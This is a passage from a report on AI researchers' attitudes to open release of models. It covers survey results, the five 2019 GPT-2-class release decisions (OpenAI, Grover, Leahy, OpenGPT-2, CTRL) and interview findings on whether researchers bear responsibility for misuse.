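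| Strongly consider offering powerful models only through an API | 76.5% | 7.8% |

The experts wanted companies to be open about safety and cautious about releasing model weights, a position similar to one Bostrom had argued for. The open-sourcing statement drew more disagreement than almost any other in the survey, although only seven people disagreed. The lower support for API-only release is harder to interpret because that statement was worded more softly than the rest, with companies expected only to "strongly consider" the practice. Schuett and colleagues suspect that firmer wording would have reduced agreement further.

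They also suspect that abstract wording raised agreement throughout the survey. It is easier to agree that a company should assess harm than to agree that it should delay a particular model by six months. A majority supported 49 of the 50 statements, and average support was about 85%, so 84% for one statement doesn't indicate unusual enthusiasm.

Polls outside the research community are less informative. *Research* (Angert, 2023), a press release for OpenUK, reported that 75% of business professionals wanted large language models to be open. OpenUK represents Britain's open-technology sector and published the result just before the government's AI Safety Summit, so it had an interest in the answer. In the same poll, 70% called open models important for fair competition and for Britain's AI capabilities, both common arguments for openness. Business customers may also want open models because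 they expect to pay less for them.

Opinion looks more evenly divided when a question mentions an extreme danger. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, cites a 2025 YouCongress poll in which AI experts split over banning future open-source models that people could use to create weapons of mass destruction. Mentioning the weapons makes the possible harm vivid, while the word "ban" may put off people who would accept a milder restriction. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *What does the public think about AI* stresses that survey results depend heavily on question framing, sampling and timing, a warning that applies especially to this poll.

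Members of the public may not have settled opinions on such technical matters. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their respondents' answers with those from British public surveys on the benefits and harms of AI, how far systems should explain their decisions, and training data, but not on open-source models. On training data, 25% of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of the researchers. A question about model weights would probably produce at least as many "don't know" answers unless the interviewer first explained what weights are, and that explanation could influence the result.

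### What researchers worry about

Fear of misuse and fear of concentrated power support opposite policies on release. O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents to write what worried them most about AI, then sorted 3,718 answers into categories. The largest category, at 10.6%, was deliberate harmful use. Concentration of power accounted for 3.9%, development driven by profit for 3.2% and the conduct of technology companies for 2.1%. The team could place an answer in up to three categories, so these last three may overlap, and together they cover at most 9.2% of answers.

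The two fears were about equally common as a main worry, and most people named neither. Others wrote about false information, lost jobs, exaggerated claims or biased systems. In 2024, only 3.4% wrote about existential risk, meaning an irreversible catastrophe for humanity, although advocates of restriction often stress such disasters. Some of the others may still have thought such a catastrophe possible, since the question allowed only one main worry.

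Many people who did not name industry's influence as their main worry were still troubled by it. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked directly, a majority agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting research priorities. An earlier report on the same survey, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), lists concern about who sets research agendas among its main findings. Someone with this concern might support open models so that universities can do work that companies neglect. But the published percentages don't show whether the people who distrusted industry also wanted open models.

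Some results do connect beliefs with attitudes. About half of the respondents (51%) thought AGI was inevitable. They were more likely than the rest to want AI developed as quickly as possible, but also more likely to name existential risk or the control of AI as their main worry (5% against 1%). The same belief about the future can go with enthusiasm in some people and alarm in others. Whittlestone and Ovadya suspected that most disagreement about publication comes from beliefs of this sort. To test this, researchers would need to ask each person how likely they think misuse is, how much they care about concentrated power, and what they would release, and then see which answers predict what people would release.

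### University and company researchers

The 2019 team found no significant difference between company staff and academics in their opinions about sharing, and Schuett and colleagues found none on any individual statement. If financial interest strongly shaped these opinions, company staff should be less keen on sharing than academics. On a scale from −2 to 2, company staff gave the statement against unsafe open-sourcing an average of 1.24, compared with 1.36 from academics and 1.27 from people at non-profit groups and think tanks. Company staff were, if anything, slightly less enthusiastic about restricting powerful models to an API, even though several of their employers make money by selling API access.

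O'Donovan and colleagues found a similarly small gap on training data. In their survey, 47% of academics and 43% of industry researchers wanted companies to train only on material whose creators had given explicit permission, even though such a rule would cost the industry researchers' employers a great deal.

These results count against the idea that researchers simply adopt their employer's commercial position. They are weaker evidence about companies, however, because both large surveys recruited people through their papers, which excluded engineers whose employers keep all their work secret. That exclusion would make company and university researchers look more alike than they are.

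The expert group was also small, with 25 respondents from AI companies and about a dozen from each of the other main groups. Only a very large difference on a single statement would have been statistically significant in a sample of that size. The team drew many of its statements from what the companies already did or planned to do, which may help explain why company staff agreed with the list as a whole more than academics did.

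### Open peer review

Researchers can want openness in one part of their work and resist it in another. Peer review, in which researchers judge papers submitted to a conference, is one example. In *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*, Rao, Payan and colleagues (2025) surveyed people involved in the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference. The organisers sent out the survey in late August 2025, and 2,385 people completed it, about 40% of them doctoral students.

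ICLR publishes every submission with its reviews, including the papers it rejects, while keeping the reviewers anonymous. Other conferences publish less. Rao and colleagues asked respondents to choose between closed, partly open and fully open policies for several things:

- For reviews, 33% wanted to publish all of them. Another 56% wanted to publish those of accepted papers and let the authors of rejected papers decide about theirs.
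- For public comments, 38% would allow them at any time after the submission deadline, and 45% only after the conference had announced its decisions.
- For rejected manuscripts, about 27% wanted to publish them all.

Although 89% of respondents supported some openness about reviews, barely a quarter wanted conferences to publish every rejected paper. Respondents worried that later reviewers would hold an earlier rejection against a paper, and 41% ranked this as the most important effect of fully open reviewing, ahead of any benefit. Around 30% said they sometimes avoided submitting to fully open conferences. Yet about 72% thought that publishing rejected papers could deter people from submitting worthless ones written by AI. Many respondents must therefore have seen a benefit to the field but not supported the policy, probably because authors themselves would bear the harm.

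None of these questions concerned the release of models. A researcher could want every review published to make decisions fairer but model weights withheld to prevent misuse, or want every model released but reviews kept confidential so that people can criticise senior colleagues frankly. Rao and colleagues did not ask how views on the two issues were combined, so their finding that AI researchers support openness in peer review does not show what those researchers think about releasing weights.

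Their comparison with an earlier survey also shows that results depend on which answers respondents can choose. In 2013, 80% of ICLR participants said they would recommend fully open reviewing over closed reviewing. In 2025, support for the fully open option was between 25% and 40%, depending on what the conference would publish. Enthusiasm may have fallen, and some other measures did fall, including the share who thought open reviewing made decisions fairer. But the 2013 respondents had only two options, and many might have chosen a partly open policy if offered one. Questions about whether models should be "open" or "closed" have the same defect, because they leave out staged release, restricted access and other intermediate options.

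### The people who did not answer

The 2019 survey had a response rate of 17%, so estimating support among everyone invited requires an assumption about the other 83%. Pre-publication review had the support of 59% of respondents, who made up about 10% of everyone invited. Overall support could in principle lie anywhere from 10%, if no nonrespondents were in favour, to 93%, if all of them were. It would fall below half if fewer than about 48% of nonrespondents were in favour, which is quite possible.

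The difference in support for sharing methods and sharing models is much more secure. Respondents favoured compulsory sharing of methods over compulsory sharing of trained models by 62 points. To cancel that out, the authors who didn't respond would have had to favour compulsory sharing of models by about 13 points. That would be strange, because almost anyone who thinks researchers must always share the model would also expect them to describe how they made it. Non-response can easily distort the level of support for a policy, but it's less likely to reverse the order in which people rank what to share.

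O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the number of people who began their survey, but the 4,260 sets of answers they analysed came from about 4% of the people they emailed. A large sample reduces random error but not the bias that arises when people choose whether to respond. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people who choose to answer such questions are unlikely to represent the field perfectly.

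Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored an invitation to a large survey of AI researchers. She said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that she generally doesn't answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She guessed that surveys attract junior people with less email and people eager to share their views. The survey therefore missed the views of someone at a company that plays a large part in the debate about openness.

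The expert survey had a much higher response rate, 55%, but Schuett and colleagues chose whom to invite and say they probably favoured people they already knew. Of the 33 respondents who let them publish their names, 11 worked at Google DeepMind, one at Hugging Face and none at Meta. The list also includes Solaiman, Shevlane, Dafoe, Krakovna and Whittlestone, who had all written about openness before. The 84% therefore partly reflects the views of people who had helped to develop the arguments for caution. It is useful evidence of what specialists in AI safety and governance thought in spring 2023, but these specialists do not represent everyone who builds models.

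Language also limits the samples. O'Donovan and colleagues offered their survey only in English and recruited researchers who had published in English. Of the respondents who named the country where they worked, 8% named China and 25% named the United States. Chinese developers now publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so the survey provides little evidence about the opinions of one of the most important groups.

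### Opinions and release decisions

None of these teams compared respondents' opinions about models with what those respondents later published or withheld. Anonymity makes this difficult. Schuett and colleagues, for example, collected names in a separate form so that nobody could connect them to the answers, which probably made people more candid. A team could instead ask respondents to report their own recent releases in the same questionnaire, although people might remember their conduct as more principled than it was. A better method would be to survey researchers before a project ends and, with their permission, check afterwards what they released.

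The answers also don't show why people gave them. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their survey, which offered only a scale of agreement. An answer could reflect a value, a belief or an interest, as could a director's vote to publish.

Even a complete account of researchers' opinions would leave out who decides what to release. A doctoral student can usually post the code for her own paper, perhaps after talking to her supervisor. A researcher at a large company may firmly believe that models should be open, but executives and lawyers decide whether to publish the weights. Researchers can still influence that decision if enough of them share this belief and threaten to leave. Finding out whether this happens requires studying the people and companies involved in particular releases.

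## Five groups with GPT-2-class language models in 2019, and what each released

In 2019, four research teams and one student trained language models, then made different decisions about publishing them. The largest model from each had roughly 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. All five could read the same technical papers and knew that OpenAI had warned about misuse, so the episode is close to a comparison of people with the same information. Shevlane reconstructed most of it in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers.

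| Who built it | Largest model | What they shared | Main reason they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-2, 1.5 billion | Smaller versions from February, the full model in November | Time to study misuse, and a precedent for caution |
| University of Washington and Ai2 | Grover, 1.5 billion | Code and smaller versions in May, the largest by email, then publicly in September | Defenders need strong models to detect fake text |
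| Connor Leahy | A GPT-2 replication, 1.5 billion | Code and smaller versions in June, never the largest | Support for a norm of caution, after first planning to publish |
| Two Brown University students | OpenGPT-2, 1.5 billion | The weights and dataset in August | Many others could build the same thing |
| Salesforce | CTRL, 1.6 billion | All trained models in September | Scientific openness |

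### OpenAI's staged release

GPT-2 learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. It could continue a few opening lines for several paragraphs that mostly made sense, although users often needed several attempts to get a good result. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. A version with 355 million followed in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November.

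OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explained that the company feared fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. Releasing the model in stages gave staff time to see how people used each version before they published the next. They watched online forums with a history of spreading disinformation, and gave four university groups access to the larger versions for research. They found some talk of misuse on the forums, mostly from people with little technical skill, and no sign that anybody had built a working tool. They acknowledged that they would probably not have noticed misuse by a government or a sophisticated criminal group.

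OpenAI's staff were unsure how dangerous GPT-2 was. A senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, remembered sitting in an airport generating fake news about Brexit and being startled by how good the model had become. Some people had urged him not to release it before the American midterm elections of November 2018. He also described the decision as partly symbolic. He expected AI to improve quickly, and thought researchers needed to start changing their publication habits while the stakes were low in order to be ready when the stakes were high. OpenAI also had a competitive reason to move first. Google researchers had just mentioned long, realistic articles as an exciting use of their own language model, and Cameron wanted OpenAI to frame the discussion before Google did.

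OpenAI did not release its 1.5B model until November, although comparable models had become public in August and September. Once they had, fear of misuse alone would have given OpenAI little reason to keep waiting. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI said it had kept to its plan in order to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process". It had already called the decision an experiment in February, so it did not invent this explanation afterwards to justify the delay.

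Cameron admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision to publish the full model. OpenAI also reported a survey in which people gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version released in August. The company took this small difference as a reason to release the full model.

### Grover, a fake-news generator for defenders

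In late May 2019, researchers at the University of Washington and Ai2 announced Grover, a model with the same basic design as GPT-2 but trained only on news articles. Given a headline, a date and the name of a news site, it could write a matching article. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) asked people to rate how trustworthy articles seemed. When Grover rewrote pieces from propaganda sites, their average score rose from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3. Grover was probably more useful than GPT-2 for writing propaganda.

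The team had built Grover to study how to detect such text. A version adapted for detection could distinguish Grover's articles from human ones with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best other detector. The team concluded that if developers kept text generators private, nobody would have a good defence against attackers who built their own. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, told Shevlane, "I think the biggest danger is not releasing it."

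Even so, the team did not put the largest generator online at first. It published the training code, the smaller generators, and detectors of every size. Zellers sent the largest generator to researchers who emailed him, vetting them mainly by searching for their names on Google. He told Shevlane that he was not worried about the model but that some colleagues were, and he thought immediate publication might "rub people the wrong way". In September the team released the largest generator publicly, noting that other large models were by then available.

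Grover and GPT-2 had similar release schedules for nearly opposite reasons. OpenAI held GPT-2 back because it thought publication might be harmful. Zellers thought secrecy was more dangerous, but held Grover back for a few months out of consideration for people who disagreed.

Zellers's results support access for defenders more clearly than they support publication. The detector that reached 92% accuracy was trained on 5,000 Grover articles. When trained on only a few articles from the largest model, it did no better than guessing, but adding articles from a smaller Grover raised its accuracy to about 78%. Defenders could therefore have learned something useful from the smaller models alone. In *Why We Released Grover* (2019), Zellers suggested a more collective method, in which researchers would study the code of a small version of a risky model and then vote on whether to publish the larger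 one. This resembles the vote that Bostrom and colleagues recommend to counter the unilateralist's curse, though Zellers admitted that his sketch had problems to resolve.

### Connor Leahy's reversal

Leahy was an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had taught himself machine learning in his spare time. He spent about 200 hours, mostly in April and May 2019, trying to rebuild the largest GPT-2. He estimated that the computing would have cost about $43,000, but Google provided it free through a programme for researchers.

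He called himself a "curious hacker", and his motives resembled those of the hacker culture behind free software. He told Shevlane that he distrusted authority and had seen OpenAI's decision as "a big entity that's hoarding information". OpenAI had also made GPT-2 mysterious and forbidden, which he thought might have put off established academics but made replication more exciting to a hacker like him.

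On 6 June, Leahy (2019) posted a technical account, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, and a long essay defending his plan to publish his full-sized replication of GPT-2. He had already released two smaller models, one of them slightly larger than the biggest GPT-2 then available. He planned to release the full-sized model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to, and he asked readers to try to change his mind. He also emailed OpenAI.

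The next day, Leahy had a video call with Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, and two of the researchers who had built GPT-2. Clark told him more about how people might misuse the model than OpenAI had said in public, and described Russian disinformation on social media during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy came away with a better opinion of OpenAI and more concern about the possible harm, but he still intended to publish.

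Leahy next spoke with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley that studies how to make very advanced AI safe. Shlegeris conceded that releasing this model would probably do little damage, but he worried about much more powerful future systems, whose developers would need time to make them safe. If other researchers ridiculed or undercut any laboratory that asked for more time, developers would learn to rush. He saw GPT-2 as an early chance to establish a better habit, and thought that releasing the model would make Leahy a well-known example of someone who broke it.

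Leahy agreed at once. On 13 June he announced he would keep the model private. He said he still stood by most of his first essay, but that researchers should be able to delay a release without being punished, even if their fears turned out wrong. He later described the existing norm to Shevlane as "publish everything or we will make fun of you", and said he had been part of the problem.

Between the two announcements, OpenAI helped him test his model properly, and it was much weaker than he had thought. *Addendum*, a short post from the same day, gave its scores on three standard tests of how well a model predicts text, where lower numbers are better. On two of them it scored 43.8 and 109.5, compared with 18.7 and 8.6 for GPT-2. He doubted it was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. But he thought he had found its faults and that a skilled person might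 use the model as a shortcut to a better one. Publishing it would also have undermined his argument.

This makes his decision less impressive as a sacrifice, since the model would have disappointed people anyway. Readers of *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a forum post that quotes his essays at length, argued about this. One commenter thought that the failure must have been embarrassing, that a principled refusal let Leahy feel he had still played a part in history, and that he had listened because important people treated him with respect. The post's author replied that if Leahy had only wanted attention, a friendly hour with OpenAI should have changed his plan, but it did not. That reply is good but incomplete, because Leahy already admired MIRI and had come to distrust OpenAI, and he may have been readier to accept an argument from someone he looked up to.

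Despite these doubts, Leahy's case is unusually good evidence about motives. He stated his reasons publicly before and after he changed his mind, only a week apart, and they broadly match what he later told Shevlane. Information from Clark changed Leahy's beliefs about misuse, but not enough to change his decision. Shlegeris barely changed those beliefs and instead pointed to the example that publication would set. Leahy already cared about the safety of advanced AI. In June 2019 he probably realised that this existing value applied to GPT-2 and gave it more weight than his dislike of secrecy.

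In *Transcript of Currents 038*, the host of The Jim Rutt Show introduced Leahy as a principal of EleutherAI, the volunteer group that published GPT-J in 2021. That year Leahy also made the group's public case for releasing a large language model, arguing that independent researchers needed such models to work on AI safety and that rich companies and governments could build their own anyway. He then became more cautious. In 2022 he co-founded Conjecture, an AI safety company that adopted rules for keeping dangerous findings secret, and in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. He seems to have been concerned about advanced AI throughout, but he changed his view of how publication would affect the risks.

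### The two full releases

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, were the first to publish a working equivalent of the largest GPT-2. They released it in August 2019, two days after OpenAI published its 774-million-parameter version. On most tests of text prediction, their model was slightly worse than the full GPT-2 and better than the 774-million-parameter version.

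Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to copy, and that two master's students with no experience of language modelling had just copied it. They thought their own release would add little danger, since many others could do the same. They also justified the release by citing Grover, whose code they had modified to build their model, as evidence that defenders needed such models.

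The students' reasons were mainly beliefs about marginal risk and defence. These were plausible, but their own project was weak evidence that anyone could replicate GPT-2. They estimated that one training run cost about $50,000 in computing, and they had used free computing worth about $500,000 to experiment with ten models. Gokaslan told Shevlane that most of this was wasted and that a patient person could have managed on less than $10,000. A criminal gang or a small company could have afforded that, but it would still have been a lot for someone who merely wanted to cause trouble.

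Salesforce, a business software company, published CTRL in September. It was slightly larger than GPT-2 and easier to direct, because users could choose a label such as "Reviews" or "Horror", or ask for text in the style of a particular internet forum, including one devoted to conspiracy theories. Critics of OpenAI had said that GPT-2 was too hard to control to be much use for propaganda, and CTRL partly removed that obstacle.

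In *CTRL* (2019), Nitish Keskar and colleagues at Salesforce called openness and replicability "central aspects of the scientific ethos" and said that they were releasing every trained version of their model for that reason. Their reasoning is close to Merton's norm of common ownership, extended from findings to models, and is the most direct appeal to openness as a value among the explanations in this episode. They also argued that scientists had a poor record of governing dangerous technologies by voluntary restraint. Salesforce separately repeated the argument that defenders needed access.

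Before release, Salesforce's researchers worked through misuse scenarios and asked for a review by experts at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups. They added a code of conduct, which they admitted had no legal force, and asked users to email them about how they were using the model. They did not contact OpenAI's policy team, although their release would end whatever remained of the delay.

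CTRL is a clear example of pre-publication review that ended in full release, though it is hard to tell how likely the reviewers were to recommend anything else. The Partnership on AI's founding principles included a commitment to open research, but it was also exploring reasons for caution. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* (Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley) describes a dinner that the Partnership held with OpenAI in March 2019, at which AI researchers acted as a company's review panel. Of 20 participants surveyed afterwards, some thought openness was almost always best, some favoured review before publication, and others wanted sharing within trusted groups. They agreed that if the field was going to restrict research, it should have common rules. Salesforce had no such rules to follow when it released CTRL six months later.

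### How much time OpenAI gained

Shevlane estimates that about four to seven months passed before a malicious person could have downloaded a model similar to the largest GPT-2. The range probably depends on which model one counts. Grover appeared after almost four months, and a dishonest applicant might easily have got its largest version by email. The Brown model appeared after six months and CTRL after seven. If OpenAI had published everything in February, as AI researchers normally did, there would have been no delay.

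Nobody knows whether the delay prevented any harm. OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse before or after similar models became available, which could mean that the precautions worked, that GPT-2 was never very useful to criminals, or that the people misusing it hid it well. During the delay, researchers did some work on detection and on how extremists might adapt the model. Solaiman later noted that staged release has no standard timetable, and that serious research on a model's social effects can take from several weeks to years.

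Clark, who had since moved to Anthropic, returned to the decision in a 2024 essay. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, highlighted a passage in which Clark compared forecasting AI risks to trading on the financial markets, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. In another passage, which *GPT2 five years on* quotes, Clark said he had come to prefer a few policies that would be good in any future over a confident bet on one risk forecast. He was questioning the forecast behind the decision rather than the wish to prevent harm.

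Such models have since become much cheaper to train. In a January 2026 note that Willison reproduced, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy put the cost of training GPT-2 in 2019 at about $43,000 and said he could now train a slightly better model for about $73. Staged release could only have kept GPT-2 scarce for a while. This mattered less to people who agreed with Shlegeris, because they hoped the habit of caution would outlast the model.

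### Other explanations for the different choices

The five groups made their decisions at different times, and each release changed the situation for later groups. In February, nobody could download a model comparable to the full GPT-2. By the time Salesforce published CTRL, the Brown model was already online, so CTRL added less risk than the same release would have in the spring. Some of the difference between OpenAI's decision in February and Salesforce's in September may therefore reflect new facts rather than different values. The models also differed more than their sizes suggest. Leahy's was weak, while Grover and CTRL were easier to steer than GPT-2.

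Students could take part because they had free computing. According to Gokaslan, Google wanted people to publish work on large models that ran on its own chips, because anyone who built on that work would find it easiest to rent the same chips. The Google team also wanted to avoid bad publicity, and asked the Brown students to release their model quietly. Google's interest may have encouraged publication, but it can't explain why the Brown students published and Leahy didn't, since Google supported all three.

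OpenAI's restrictions also encouraged others to copy GPT-2. Zellers and his colleagues had asked for access, but OpenAI offered only a demonstration of a smaller version, without the weights or the ability to change how it selected words. This was not enough for the research they wanted to do, so they built Grover. The Brown students had also hoped to study GPT-2 but could not get it. Shevlane concludes that the limited access for researchers weakened the whole scheme. If OpenAI had given researchers more access, there might have been fewer similar models for anyone to release. Still, the lack of access better explains why the two teams built their own models than why they put them online, since they could have done their research in private.

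Members of several groups could advance their academic careers by publishing, and a widely discussed model like GPT-2 was a good subject for a paper. They could publish without sharing the weights. In June 2019, researchers from Facebook and Harvard published a paper on detecting machine-written text. They had trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model for the paper but did not release it.

The closest comparison is between Leahy and the two Brown students. All three were students rebuilding GPT-2 on Google's machines, and in early June Leahy was planning to release his model, as the Brown students did in August. By August, OpenAI had released a larger version of GPT-2, and the Brown students had a model that worked. Another important difference is that Leahy had long conversations with Clark and Shlegeris, while the Brown students never discussed their plans with OpenAI's policy team. They emailed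 technical questions to some of GPT-2's creators but got no answer. Shlegeris's argument might have persuaded them too, or they might have replied that the model was harmless and the norm a bad one. Leahy was persuaded despite his initial hostility to OpenAI, which suggests that the Brown students' values did not determine their choice in advance.

The five cases also make publication look more common than it was, because groups that released a model attracted more attention than those that quietly held one back. Shevlane found several that held back. Hugging Face trained its own version of GPT-2 but, despite its public commitment to open source, promised not to release a bigger model until OpenAI did. One of its employees told him that publishing first would have been unfair to OpenAI, whose work they had borrowed. The Israeli company AI21 thought people were exaggerating the danger of fake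 news, but followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the issue. NVIDIA published the code but not the weights for a model more than five times the size of GPT-2. Cameron thought it withheld the weights for fear of bad publicity. NVIDIA also had less reason to share them, since it sells the chips that people would need to train their own models.

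## Interviews: the reasons researchers and developers give

Most researchers never explain their reasons in public, though a few people involved in the GPT-2 episode did. To learn more, Shevlane interviewed 37 people between 2019 and 2021, some more than once and usually for about an hour. Some had designed OpenAI's restrictions, and others were university or company researchers who had reacted to them. He met some at conferences and emailed many researchers who had written conference papers, most of whom did not reply. A few told him they never thought about such questions and preferred to get on with their research. He suspected that several interviewees saw him almost as a journalist and felt they had to defend the field's usual habits.

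From these interviews, tweets and company statements, Shevlane identified four views of science and society that researchers used to argue against staged release. These were that scientists produce knowledge, which is good for society; that scientists can't control how people use their work; that public warnings about dangerous AI harm the field; and that society should take part in the decision.

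### Whether a trained model is knowledge or a tool

Shevlane asked the most senior researcher at a large industrial laboratory, whom he calls Heydan, what to do with a newly trained model that would make the world worse. Heydan couldn't imagine such a case, because "knowledge is in the end, I think, a net positive aspect". Heydan thought this was true even of nuclear physics, and said that Einstein had still considered the work good for the world. Shevlane points out that Einstein later called his letter in support of building the bomb a great mistake.

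Jessie, a researcher at Google, suggested that AI research might weaken totalitarian governments, since education usually does. That could be true of research that people read and learn from, but a system that recognises faces in a crowd doesn't educate the people it identifies. When Shevlane asked a few researchers how much AI research could be relevant to surveillance, one said probably all of it and another said more than half.

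A trained model could count as knowledge because other scientists can use it to check that it performs as its makers described, and because some researchers say they build intelligent systems to understand intelligence. However, people can build a model without understanding it, and anyone can use one to write propaganda without knowing how it works. Bellamy, a postdoctoral researcher who favoured openness, admitted that the inside of a model was usually just a huge array of numbers that nobody could interpret. Shevlane cites an analysis of the 1,449 papers submitted to a major conference in 2019, which found only about ten on interpreting models.

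Shevlane concludes that a model is both information and a tool. People can share its files like a document and run them on a suitable computer to do practical work. With other information, people can often share the harmless part and keep the rest private. A sniffer dog, for example, can tell the police whether a bag contains drugs without revealing what else is in it. A model is harder to split this way, because the same weights produce both the harmful and the harmless results.

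Microsoft feared that its chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive replies, so it published most of the system but left out the code needed to generate text. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it fully.

Hosted access avoids this difficulty because people use a model without receiving its files. OpenAI took this approach in 2020 with GPT-3, a model more than 100 times the size of GPT-2. OpenAI could therefore allow people to write poems with GPT-3 and refuse to let them sort people by race, although the same model could do both.

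The distinction between knowledge and tools doesn't settle what to publish, however. OpenAI also published papers showing that language models improved predictably as developers added computing power, data and parameters. These papers were knowledge in the ordinary sense, and OpenAI couldn't control how readers used them. Some researchers who worried about very advanced AI thought the papers were more dangerous than GPT-3 because they showed other laboratories how to make progress. If those researchers were right, even scientific knowledge can be harmful to share. Heydan's argument therefore needs evidence about the effects of a particular publication, whether a paper or a model.

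Bellamy also wanted laboratories to publish models so that outsiders could find risks the makers had missed. Alexis, a doctoral student at Berkeley, agreed that open release helped the field learn what a model could do, but said that by the time outsiders discovered a released model was dangerous, it would be too late to withhold it.

Samwell, a researcher at a large academic laboratory, doubted that access to AI would lead to good defences and called the claim that it would "motivated reasoning". Samwell argued that giving everyone early nuclear technology would not have produced a defence against nuclear weapons. The comparison is probably too pessimistic for detecting fake text, since the Grover team learned something useful from its model. But the comparison still supports Shevlane and Dafoe's point that defenders gain more from publication when a good defence exists.

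### Facts, values and scientific responsibility

Heydan's view resembles an older ideal, in which scientists supply facts and leave others to judge what is good. In *Atomist or Holist?*, Greene, Dhurandhar and Shmueli (2022) use history and philosophy to examine this ideal and the dispute that began when AI conferences asked authors to discuss the social effects of their work. They call people who want to keep facts and values separate "atomists" and those who think the two are inseparable "holists".

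Atomists can appeal to the sociologist Max Weber, who argued in 1917 that science can find the best means to a goal but can't choose the goal. They want researchers to report results and policymakers to act on them. They also fear authorities imposing values on science, as the Catholic Church did when it forced Galileo to recant. They point out that experts rarely agree about values. For example, nearly all data scientists accept the same basic facts about how models make errors, but fewer would agree that a model's accuracy matters more than whether people can understand it.

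Another atomist argument is that ethical restrictions could stop useful ideas too early. Greene and colleagues give the example of Fruit, a chess program that its developer released as open source in 2004. It was much weaker than the best human players, but other programmers borrowed its ideas, and the programs that followed are now almost unbeatable. This is a good argument for sharing imperfect work, but it has less bearing on a model whose misuse could hurt people, because the chess program put nobody in danger.

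Holists reply that values influence research from the start, including the choice of problem and the definition of words such as "fairness". They also think expertise creates duties, so researchers who understand a technology better than the public does should look after the public's interests, much as a doctor looks after a patient's. Greene and colleagues take the atomists' concerns seriously and want ethics reviewers to have technical training, but they say most philosophers now doubt that facts and values separate cleanly. One of the three is mostly an atomist, another is mostly a holist, and the third is somewhere in between.

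Even if atomists are right about facts and values, it doesn't follow that researchers should publish. The claim that knowledge benefits society is partly a value judgement, because it depends on what counts as a benefit. A consistent atomist could report that a model writes convincing fake news, but couldn't conclude from this alone that anyone ought to release the model. Scientists who say that society should make the moral decisions still make one of them on society's behalf when they release a model's weights, because nobody can withdraw the weights afterwards.

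Greene and colleagues admit that their two types don't capture a lot of the variety among researchers. Salesforce's researchers, for example, fit neither type well, because they cited the scientific ethos as a reason to publish their model CTRL but also asked outsiders to help them consider its risks.

### Who can control how people use a model

Many of Shevlane's interviewees accepted that AI could cause harm but thought that preventing it was someone else's job. Frankie, an American researcher, said of misuse, "That's not something that researchers choose or do anything about." Another interviewee, Sam, thought researchers should explain the risks to governments and the public, who could then act. This view is partly sensible, because governments, unlike researchers, can prosecute a fraudster.

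Noel, a professor who also worked for a large technology company, took the argument further. Noel said that any technology can be harmful, since someone could stab a person in the eye with a pen. Shevlane asked whether a bomb was better suited to harm than a pen, and Noel said no, because the effects of both depended on society. Society does affect how people use a technology, but it is hard to believe that a bomb's design makes no difference.

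Charlie, a doctoral student in North America, rejected the idea that society simply decides how to use its tools. Charlie argued that nobody runs the world economy and that incentives often push people towards results none of them chose. If Charlie is right, researchers who leave the decision to society may find that no one makes it.

Elliot, a doctoral student in Canada, expected his research to be harmful but carried on because, he said, "If I don't do it, someone else would." As the earlier table of benefits and harms showed, this belief should normally reduce the expected benefits of a release as well as the expected harms. It also allowed Elliot to admit that the work might be harmful without having to stop.

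Salesforce's researchers made a more careful version of the argument in a paper that accompanied CTRL. They estimated that training GPT-2 cost $250,000, while adapting another language model, BERT, to a reading task cost about $3. Because users could change a published model so cheaply, they thought responsibility should extend to the wider community. They also had doubts about voluntary restraint. Shevlane calls these doubts arguably circular, since the researchers were using their own lack of restraint to justify a release.

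Robin, who worked on policy at OpenAI, agreed that training a model costs much more than adapting it but drew the opposite conclusion, that a laboratory has the most influence before it releases the weights. This conclusion also suited OpenAI's business, since the company began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, so the disagreement doesn't show that values led the two to different conclusions.

Shevlane largely agrees with Robin. He argues that researchers who publish their weights "abdicate control" over how people use them. On this account, Frankie's powerlessness is both a reason given for open release and a result of it. Researchers who publish weights can still choose the training data carefully and write good documentation, which may reduce bias or accidents but does little against deliberate misuse. For instance, adding more Uyghur faces to a training set might make a facial recognition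 system fairer to Uyghurs, but would also make it more useful to a government that wanted to track them.

Shevlane accepts that hosted access gives a few companies a great deal of power, but thinks it also makes AI easier for democratic governments to regulate. A regulator can order one company to block a harmful use far more easily than it can inspect thousands of separate computers. Cameron, the senior OpenAI employee, told him that small companies shouldn't be making these decisions but had to while there were no decent regulations.

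This answer works only if governments act, and act well. An authoritarian government could also order a company to block the government's critics. A developer's control over a capability lasts only until someone else publishes a similar model. Shevlane's claim about lost control is convincing, but it isn't evidence that companies or governments will use that control well.

### The deepfake developers

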